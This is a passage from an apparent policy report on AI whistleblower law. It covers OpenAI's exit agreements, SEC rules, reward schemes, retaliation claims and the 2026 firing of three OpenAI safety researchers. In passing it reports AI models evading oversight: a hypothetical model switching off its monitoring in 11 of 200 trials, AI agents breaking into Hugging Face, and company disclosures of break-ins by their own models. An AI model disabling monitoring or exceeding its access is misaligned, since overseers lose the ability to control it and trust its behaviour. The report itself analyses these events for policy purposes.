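It is harder to find anything the letter caused Congress to do. The News International credits it with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a safety bill, but Reuters reports that Thune was already working on the bill in July. Later in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Senator Mark Warner promised to keep pushing his bill after an objection stopped his attempt (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Many Democrats told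 Solender that they would act in 2027 if they won a majority. They take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), so it should soon be clear whether they will act.

The companies reacted faster. Within a week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. These reactions can't be attributed to Coxon alone, because AI companies were disclosing break-ins by their own models at the same time. Coxon agreed to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October. The Council got Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to send representatives to the same hearing by warning it might subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

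Coxon had very little legal protection. SB 53 probably didn't cover him, since his job was to train models, and it doesn't protect posts on X. He couldn't be fired because he had resigned, but resigning cost him his equity. Anthropic could still have fired Hubinger and Marks. California forbids employers to punish staff for political activity, which might include publicly calling for new laws, but a court could decide that a post about the dangers of an employer's own product doesn't count.

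His most widely quoted claims were about the whole industry, and he could make them without revealing a secret. That helped the claims spread, but it also gave officials nothing specific to investigate and made the claims easier to dismiss. One senior Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Joan's 11 trials would be much harder to dismiss, though they would probably interest far fewer people.

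### Secrets and dangerous details

AI companies have good reasons to keep some warnings out of the press. An account of how a model evaded its monitoring could help another model do the same, and the record of a biological test might contain instructions for making a weapon. Details of training methods could help competitors. Researchers may also write less frankly if they expect their notes to be published.

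But a company can use the same reasons to hide results that are merely embarrassing. Joan could tell a journalist, without helping hackers, that the model switched off its monitoring in 11 of 200 trials. The prompts and logs could help them, so she should give those only to officials.

Luis can't easily separate the warning from the details, because saying where the agents are probing would show other attackers where to look. People who find flaws in ordinary software have the same problem. They usually tell the maker privately and publish later, often after about 90 days, which gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason not to ignore it. A similar rule could work for many AI warnings, but it would need an exception for emergencies like Luis's, where the tests may start on Monday.

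A 2016 US federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't mention dangers that break no law, so an engineer who sent confidential logs about such a danger to an official might have to rely on a whistleblower statute if her employer sued. Congress could fix this by extending the protection to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

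The case for confidentiality also depends on whether officials can act on what they receive. It is reasonable to ask Luis to keep his logs away from reporters if a regulator can read them over the weekend and postpone the tests. No American regulator clearly has that power, so companies that want to keep such warnings out of the press have a good reason to support creating one that does.

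## Confidentiality terms, equity and rewards: what speaking up costs

Joan, an engineer, may know which official to tell, but she still has to decide whether she can accept the consequences of speaking up. She signed several contracts when she joined her company, and much of her pay comes as shares she can't freely sell. If she is in the United States on a work visa, she may also need her employer's support to stay.

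### What an engineer signs

A confidentiality clause forbids staff to reveal non-public information, such as Joan's 11 trials. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even if they use only public facts. Jacob Coxon's most widely quoted claims revealed no secrets, so a confidentiality clause could hardly have stopped him from posting them when he left Anthropic, but a non-disparagement clause might have.

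Many employers also make staff take disputes to a private arbitrator. Arbitration has no jury, the hearings are usually closed, and judges can rarely overturn the result. The 11 trials might become public if Joan sued over a dismissal in court, but probably not if she had to go to arbitration. California tried to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of a job, but in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that federal arbitration law overrides the state's ban.

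AI companies usually pay staff partly in equity (shares, or units that work like shares), which employees earn over several years. An employee who leaves normally keeps the equity she has already earned, called "vested" equity, but loses the rest. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. That equity is worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year, or around a million dollars over four years, and more if the company's value rises.

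Until a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, staff can often sell their vested shares only in a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges and controls. A company that can't take Joan's vested shares away could therefore still keep her from selling them for years.

A worker on an H-1B visa, the most common type among skilled foreign staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Dismissal can also undo years of progress towards permanent residence. She faces these risks even if her employer never mentions them. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't currently mention immigration, but Gitau and colleagues want it to treat the withdrawal of visa support as retaliation. Workers with a credible claim could then stay and work for up to two years, or longer if their complaint was still pending.

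### OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. His exit papers included a promise never to criticise OpenAI. He didn't sign, although refusing put his vested equity at risk. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, values that equity at about $1.7 million, while Sayidali and colleagues put it at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

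The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and a former employee would break the agreement just by admitting it existed, according to a passage reprinted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. In two cases Vox examined, the company gave people seven days to sign and resisted when they asked for more time.

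OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Four days later Vox published the April 2023 papers that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. Business Insider reports that they gave the company sweeping powers over staff's equity units and that Altman had signed them. He may still not have known about the provision, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

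On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It released former staff from their existing clauses unless the obligation was mutual, a condition Quartz quotes from the company's statement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes those released as a majority of past employees. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, though he did not know he would when he refused to sign.

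If Altman was right that OpenAI never cancelled anybody's shares, the company kept the threat in place for about five years without carrying it out. Nobody outside the company knows how many people signed or what they would otherwise have said.

### The right to warn

Kokotajlo and 12 others published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

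It asked AI companies to accept four principles. Under these, companies would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested pay. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stay protected. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

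The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. But the signatories agreed that staff should try an anonymous channel first once an adequate one exists. One of them, William Saunders, separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions (Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*). By that test, Joan's 11 trials are confidential but probably not a trade secret.

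Few specific public accusations accompanied the letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in a newspaper article about the group. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have said so little because of confidentiality agreements, or because they had little more to say.

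Whistleblowers then complained to the SEC, in a letter that became public in July. The National Law Review lists four allegations about OpenAI's agreements: their non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, staff had to keep the agreements secret, and staff had to give up any government reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. No public enforcement action seems to have followed.

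The companies have partly met the first demand. In June 2024 OpenAI said that former employees could sell shares on the same terms as current ones. That July Anthropic admitted that some of its agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it was removing them and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. SB 53 and the EU's reporting tool have since created anonymous routes to directors and regulators. The fourth demand has made the least progress, and no American law clearly grants it.

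### Which terms the law voids

American securities law has the strongest rule against such contracts. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, makes it illegal to hinder anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains that a company can break the rule by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or even threatening to.

In the first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the warning had silenced. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards. That case confirms that the rule also applies to AI companies that haven't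 listed their shares.

In the year to September 2024 the SEC brought a record 11 cases under the rule, twice as many as the year before. One led to an $18 million penalty against J.P. Morgan, the largest so far for breaking this rule alone, according to the SEC. The bank had required customers who accepted certain settlements to promise not to contact the SEC on their own initiative. The agency's whistleblower report for the following year mentions no such cases, which may mean the SEC has become less interested in them.

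The rule covers only what people tell the SEC about securities violations. It would protect Joan if her company had misled investors by hiding the 11 trials, but it wouldn't void a contract that stopped her from telling California's Attorney General about a dangerous model.

SB 53 bars developers from adopting or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects. Section 1102.5 forbids employers in every industry to have a policy against reporting violations to the government. Another California law, in force since 2022, voids terms in most exit agreements that stop a worker from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Employers must also tell the worker that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so, a minimum that OpenAI's seven days would probably have only just met.

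These laws would have given Kokotajlo limited help, because he wanted to be free to call OpenAI reckless, which isn't an accusation of breaking the law. California also forbids employers to withhold earned wages until a worker gives up her claims, but in *Shah v. Skillz* (2024) a state appeals court held that stock options aren't wages. Other courts have treated some kinds of shares differently, so it is unclear whether the wage law would protect an AI engineer's units.

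The pending federal bills would void any waiver of the rights they create and keep whistleblowers' retaliation claims out of compulsory arbitration. California can't exempt these claims from arbitration because another federal law prevents it, but Congress can make an exception to that law. The bills would also stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure, though the company could still write such an agreement and let staff believe that it binds them.

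That belief may be enough to keep people quiet. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them. The economists J. J. Prescott and Evan Starr found a similar effect with contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. Many workers wrongly thought that such a contract bound them, and learning the truth reduced its influence on their decisions but did not end it. Gitau and colleagues therefore want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and ban the clauses themselves. Sayidali and colleagues would also add a sentence making it retaliation to take back someone's equity. Without it, employees could have to litigate for years to find out whether the bill covers this form of pay.

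### Paying people to report

Some American laws reward whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person who volunteers original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives between 10 and 30% of what the SEC collects. Her share can rise if she also used her employer's internal reporting channel. The money comes from a fund financed by wrongdoers' penalties.

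By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). It awarded about $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 financial year and $158 million to 65 in 2026, bringing the total to more than $2.4 billion. Annual awards vary greatly, and reached $600 million in 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, thinks the agency has become stingier, though her law firm represents whistleblowers. Future awards may also be smaller because sanctions have fallen. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the 2026 financial year, against about $8.2 billion two years earlier, when more than half came from one case.

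Several studies have asked whether rewards produce better reports or just more of them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud on the government a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. They found no sign that health care had more frivolous suits. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

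Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) partly avoided this problem by comparing False Claims Act suits with one another. When the expected reward was higher, people filed more suits. The government also investigated longer and joined a larger share of the cases, and more of them ended in settlements. If most of the additional suits had been baseless, the government would probably have joined a smaller share.

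Rewards may also deter wrongdoing. The SEC programme newly exposed some companies to paid whistleblowers, while similar state laws already covered others. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared the two groups and estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22% among the newly exposed companies.

The evidence on motives is less favourable to rewards. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) gave more than 2,000 American employees hypothetical cases with different combinations of duties, protections and payments. Money mattered less when people thought the conduct was seriously wrong, and offering it could discourage them from reporting. An engineer who fears a disaster may therefore need assurance that she won't be ruined more than she needs a reward. All of this research concerns fraud or other misconduct, and none of it tests warnings about AI.

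### The sum for an AI company

None of the main AI laws pays whistleblowers a reward. If California added the SEC's award percentages to SB 53, Joan would receive between $100,000 and $300,000 from a maximum penalty of $1 million. If it also copied the SEC's threshold, she would get nothing for a single violation, because the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

| Law and highest penalty | 10% share | 30% share |
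|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation: $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| SB 53 before its late amendments: $10 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| EU AI Act, fines on providers of general-purpose models (3% of turnover), for a company with turnover of $50 billion: $1.5 billion | $150 million | $450 million |

The most a whistleblower could earn from a single violation of SB 53 is about one year's equity for the median engineer at Anthropic, and less than a fifth of what Kokotajlo risked. Several violations would bring more, but when the legislature cut the maximum penalty late in the process, it also made any future reward of this kind too small to matter.

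The penalty needed to offset the risk depends on a few quantities. Let *L* be the value of the equity at stake and *q* the chance that she loses it. Let *P* be the penalty, *p* the chance that her report leads the state to collect it, and *s* her share. On average she comes out even if

*p* × *s* × *P* = *q* × *L*.

Suppose she has $2 million at stake, a one in two chance of losing it and a one in four chance that the state collects a penalty. With a 30% share, the penalty would have to be about $13 million for her to break even on average. With 10%, it would have to be $40 million. Nobody has measured these chances, but even if both the loss and the penalty were certain, a 30% share would require a penalty of nearly $7 million. Taxes, legal bills and years of waiting would raise the figure.

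A penalty based on revenue would easily be large enough to fund a reward. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliating against a whistleblower. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $500 million, and 10% of that would be $50 million, more than anyone needs as compensation for speaking up. A legislature could cap the reward, or pay the whistleblower's proven loss plus a modest bonus. Gitau and colleagues also suggest letting a whistleblower's unvested equity vest early. That would match how AI companies pay, but the shares might not be worth much if the report badly damaged the company.

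If OpenAI had acted on Luis's warning and secured its tests in time, there might have been no violation to fine, and so no penalty from which to pay him a percentage. A regulator could instead pay a fixed sum, from a fund like the SEC's, for a warning that its experts confirm. The Justice Department (2026) took a step in this direction in October, when it began offering $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about certain frauds, such as health-care and benefits fraud, once prosecutors bring charges. Tipsters can still qualify for larger rewards later. A payment of this size could cover a few days of a lawyer's fees, but it would hardly sway an AI engineer.

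### Objections to rewards

British financial regulators rejected rewards in 2014 because they saw no evidence that paying whistleblowers produced more or better disclosures. They also worried about malicious reports and about people letting a problem grow before reporting it. But in November 2025 the British tax authority began offering informants 15 to 30% of the tax recovered in cases worth at least £1.5 million.

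False or useless reports waste regulators' time. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 financial year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous award claims, and it barred five people that year. A state office with a handful of AI specialists would have much more trouble handling that many tips, especially now that AI can write a long, plausible one in seconds. Requiring a named person or her lawyer to vouch for each claim would help, as long as officials kept the name secret.

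Waiting is more dangerous in AI than in accounting, because the model may be in use by the time the whistleblower thinks her case is valuable enough to report. In 2025 the SEC cut eight awards for unreasonable delay, and another four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An AI whistleblower programme could go further and pay the largest share only to people who report before the model is released.

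A reward could also make a warning less convincing. Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his, so it was difficult to accuse either of speaking out for money. If Joan stood to collect $3 million, her company's lawyers would mention it constantly, and they could suggest that her team had designed the test to produce failures. The logs would still show whether the model had switched off its monitoring, so a reward would damage a claim like hers less than one that rests mainly on the speaker's judgement.

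Banning companies from cancelling vested shares or from excluding critics from tender offers would cost the public almost nothing and give nobody a reason to make up a danger. Legislators could therefore do it without first settling the argument about rewards.

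## Proving retaliation and putting it right

A whistleblower law lets a worker bring a claim after being dismissed, but it can't stop a manager from dismissing them. The company will nearly always say it had another reason. The best evidence of the real reason is usually in the company's own messages, so it matters a great deal which side has to prove what.

### Joan's claim, step by step

Suppose Joan tells California's Attorney General in May that her company's safety report left out the 11 trials. In June the Attorney General demands the test record. In September the company reorganises the evaluation team and dismisses two of its ten members, including Joan, whose manager says she was slow to finish her work.

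Joan must first show that she made a protected disclosure. This should be fairly easy, because SB 53 covers her job, lists the Attorney General as a recipient and requires only that she had reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rules.

She must also show that the company knew about her report, or at least suspected it. The Attorney General never named her, but few people knew about the trials, so the company may have guessed. An email in which an executive wonders who talked would help her. Anonymity makes this step harder, because if the company never suspected her, it can't have dismissed her for reporting it.

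Dismissal is clearly a harmful act. A company can also punish an engineer by taking her off important projects or cutting her access to models, and a California court would ask whether the change materially affected her job. A minor slight, such as a manager no longer greeting her, would not meet that test.

The next step is to connect the report with the dismissal. Managers rarely write down that they are firing someone for whistleblowing, so workers rely on indirect evidence. Joan might show that her performance reviews were good until June, that the company changed its explanation, or that slower colleagues kept their jobs.

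The company then argues in its defence that it needed to cut two people and would have chosen Joan anyway. If the defence fails, the court decides on a remedy, such as money or an order to give her back her job.

### How much the report must have mattered

Under the "but-for" test, a worker must prove that she would have kept her job if she hadn't made the report. The report needn't be the only cause of her dismissal. American workers who say their employer punished them for complaining about discrimination have had to meet this test since a Supreme Court ruling in 2013.

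The contributing-factor test requires much less of the worker, who has to show only that the report played some part in the decision. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision without the report, which roughly means showing that this is highly probable.

Suppose a jury is sure that Joan's report played some part in her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She would lose under the but-for test but win under the contributing-factor test, which requires the company to show that it is highly probable it would have dismissed her anyway.

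The Supreme Court explained the easier test in *Murray v. UBS* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to make the reports more favourable to them. The supervisor had recently given him a strong review, but then recommended removing him from the team. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, saying it was cutting jobs because of financial difficulties. A jury awarded him about $900,000 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

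An appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge hadn't told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A worker doesn't have to show that his employer was hostile to him. An employer could break the law even if it moved a whistleblower because it thought he would be happier elsewhere. This matters for AI companies because a manager might admire an evaluator's principles and still move her off a project because her warnings are slowing it down.

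In February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed Murray, a divided appeals court overturned his win and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors to ask whether his reports "tended to affect" the decision to dismiss him. The court said a jury following that instruction could have found for him even if the reports had no actual effect.

Employers object that the easier test protects underperforming workers. Someone who expects to lose her job can make a report first, and her dismissal will then look like retaliation. The objection has some merit, but an employer with good records can show that it had already planned the dismissal. If Joan's manager had put her on a list of planned dismissals in April, before she reported anything, the company would probably win.

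### SB 53 and the federal bill

SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test and requires the company to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. LawAI notes that California's general whistleblower law shifts the burden in the same way, so a worker who reports a violation of SB 53 gets this advantage even if she isn't on a safety team. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act takes the same test from the federal aviation statute. For a worker who qualifies under both, the remedies differ more than the burden of proof does.

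In California, Joan could sue immediately for damages and ask the judge for a temporary order keeping her in her job until the trial. The judge would have to consider whether leaving her out of work might discourage her colleagues from reporting. If she wins, the company may also have to pay her lawyers. LawAI criticises the official penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

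Under the federal bill, Joan would have to complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to court if it hadn't decided her case within 180 days. She could get her job back, along with twice the pay she had lost, interest, compensation for other harm and her legal costs.

Doubling lost pay would help an engineer who struggled to find work, but many AI engineers would find it easily. Courts usually subtract what a worker earns in her next job, so if a rival hired an engineer within a month, twice her lost pay would still be very little.

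Her equity would matter more, because a court might not count it as pay. Suppose she earned the $557,000 a year that Anthropic's engineers typically report, about half of it in equity, and spent a year out of work. Double back pay would be roughly $1.1 million with equity and about half that without it. Congress could avoid years of argument by specifying whether back pay includes equity.

### The record in nuclear power, aviation and finance

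Three older federal laws show how such claims tend to turn out. The Energy Reorganization Act has protected nuclear workers since 1978, and Congress added the contributing-factor test in 1992. The aviation law AIR21 followed in 2000, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

A worker under any of these laws first complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. Aviation workers have 90 days to complain and the others have 180, and a worker who misses the deadline may lose her claim. OSHA investigates, and either side can then ask for a hearing before one of the department's judges. Further appeals go to a review board and then to a federal appeals court.

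| Law | Where the claim starts | When the worker can move to a trial court | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California court | At once | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Labor Department | After 180 days without a decision | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
| Energy Reorganization Act | Labor Department | After a year without a decision | Job back, back pay, damages, legal costs |
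| AIR21 | Labor Department | Never | Job back, back pay, damages, legal costs |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Labor Department | After 180 days without a decision | Job back, back pay, damages, legal costs |

Few workers win a formal ruling. In 2008 Jennifer Levitz reported in the Wall Street Journal that the Labor Department had ruled for whistleblowers in 17 of the 1,273 complaints filed under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It had dismissed 841, about two-thirds, and the rest had been settled or withdrawn or were still pending. Richard Moberly (2007) studied the Act's first three years and found that workers won 3.6% of cases at OSHA and 6.5% before the department's judges. He concluded that officials had often read the law too narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof.

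Results for nuclear and aviation workers look broadly similar. In a typical year OSHA upholds at most a few per cent of their complaints, a larger minority settle, and it dismisses most of the rest. Across all the whistleblower laws OSHA enforced, the Government Accountability Office (2009) found that workers got a favourable outcome in about a fifth of cases in the 2007 financial year, nearly always through a settlement.

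Some complaints are weak, and companies have good reason to settle the strong ones before anyone rules on them, so these figures don't show how many honest whistleblowers lost. But poor investigations probably explain part of the result. In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general estimated that 80% of OSHA's whistleblower investigations had missed at least one essential step.

OSHA is supposed to finish an investigation within 30 days under the nuclear law and within 60 under the other two, but it rarely does. The later stages take far longer. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017, and it still hadn't reached a hearing when he died in March 2024.

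Delta Air Lines sent one of its pilots, Karlene Petitt, for a psychiatric examination after she gave executives a long safety report in January 2016. A diagnosis of bipolar disorder by Delta's doctor kept her from flying, but doctors at the Mayo Clinic disagreed with it. In December 2020 a judge awarded her $500,000, and the review board upheld the finding of retaliation in 2022.

Walter Tamosaitis warned of design problems at a plant for treating radioactive waste in Washington State. His superiors removed him from the project in July 2010 and gave him a basement office with little to do. His employer, URS, settled for $4.1 million five years later. He won that settlement partly because the nuclear law had let him leave the Labor Department's process and ask for a jury.

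An order to reinstate a whistleblower can also fail. David Welch, the finance chief of a small Virginia bank, was the first person to win a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower case before a Labor Department judge. In 2004 the judge ordered the bank to take him back. The bank refused, and in 2007 the department's review board decided that the law did not protect his complaints.

A safety engineer might find it even harder to return to her old job, because it depends on access to secrets and on colleagues who share information with her. Courts sometimes award future wages instead of reinstatement. That may be better for the engineer, but the company still loses someone who was willing to object.

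Research on whistleblowers' later careers is discouraging. In the study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 82% of the named employees who blew the whistle said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe (1999) surveyed American whistleblowers and found that about two-thirds had lost their jobs or been forced to retire. Nearly as many said employers in their field had blacklisted them. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer the survey, so the true shares could be lower.

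AI researchers seem to have done better so far. AIWI reports that two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, and that a third, Jacob Hilton, runs the Alignment Research Center. But companies were competing fiercely for AI researchers, and the signatories had made only general criticisms. An engineer who handed over their employer's test records might get fewer job offers.

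### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that it also commits companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and the White House was considering whether to give them legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

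Two days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for doing so.

OpenAI told the Journal that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. After they published a letter in response, the company said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

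OpenAI has a reasonable case for controlling what its staff share, especially about how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Signing the accord didn't give every employee permission to decide what an evaluator should see. A bank has to show auditors its accounts, but it can still dismiss a clerk who sends them customers' records outside the agreed procedure. OpenAI may also have kept quiet about the details because they are sensitive, or because employers seldom discuss individual dismissals.

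Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account of each person's conduct in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. They argue that he tried to follow the rules as they stood, but that OpenAI was still writing its policies for an unprecedented investigation.

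Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he worked with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang's case concerns an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She says she asked OpenAI to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the IT staff did not. The executive's messages appeared in Wang's inbox alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

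The researchers also deny leaking a story about models that are harder to monitor to The Information, a technology news site. They mention rumours about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

OpenAI and the researchers contradict each other most directly over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say those for the Hugging Face investigation were unfinished. Dated copies of the policies, and of any instructions Korbak received about METR, could settle much of this dispute.

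### What each side would have to prove

To win a retaliation claim under SB 53 or California's general whistleblower law, each of the three researchers would have to identify a protected report. Unfair treatment by OpenAI would not be enough on its own, because an American employer can usually dismiss someone for an honest mistake or for breaking a rule nobody had explained.

Talking to METR probably isn't enough to support a retaliation claim by Korbak, because METR is neither a public authority nor a manager. Since talking to METR was his job, his dismissal might be unfair without being illegal. He would have a better claim if he had also told a manager that OpenAI was breaking the law, for example by misdescribing the incident in something it published.

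Balesni's conversations with executives and directors seem more likely to be protected, since SB 53 covers reports to people with authority over the worker. If he told them that a particular model could evade OpenAI's control and cause a catastrophe, the law might well protect that. It probably wouldn't protect a general argument that the industry should agree on better rules.

According to Koch, Balesni says OpenAI told him it had stopped trusting him because he talked too much with outside safety groups. That remark supports his account, but it could damage a lawsuit because it suggests the company fired him for contacts the law doesn't protect. He would have to show that his warnings to his superiors also played a part.

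Wang would have the hardest claim even if her whole account is true. Telling an executive that she had opened the wrong email isn't a warning about danger or lawbreaking. Unless she had also given such a warning, whistleblower law would not help her.

If any of them passed this step, it would usually be easy to prove that the company knew about the warnings, because they would have gone to its own managers. The researchers would then need evidence that the warnings contributed to the decision. They might find messages in which executives complained about the researchers' objections, or show that colleagues had shared similar material with METR and kept their jobs.

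OpenAI would then have to show that it was highly probable it would have dismissed each of them anyway. It would need to produce the results of its investigation, the policies in force at the time and examples of how it had treated similar lapses, because its public statements would not be enough. It would have to justify each dismissal separately, since the three describe quite different conduct.

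OpenAI could point to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. But his case could also help the other side. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a document without sensitive details, to get comments from outside researchers, and that OpenAI told him a security memo he had sent to the board was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

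Much of what a judge would want to know isn't public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI hasn't said what information was shared or which organisation received it. The public also doesn't know who made the decision, what METR's agreement with OpenAI allowed, or whether any of the three researchers had reported a violation or a catastrophic danger beforehand. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

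None of the three seems to have sued. They generally have three years to do so under California's general whistleblower law. If their contracts require arbitration, the evidence might stay private even if they sue.

The accord wouldn't help them much in court because it is voluntary. Breaking it isn't in itself illegal, so an employee who reported a breach would not be reporting a violation of the law. But large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they use outside assessors. If OpenAI wrote its promise to evaluators into its framework, SB 53 would bind it to that promise, and staff could report a breach with legal protection.

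### The January dismissal and a lawsuit against xAI

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. KFGO reports that the product would have let ChatGPT write erotica. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She called the accusation "absolutely false."

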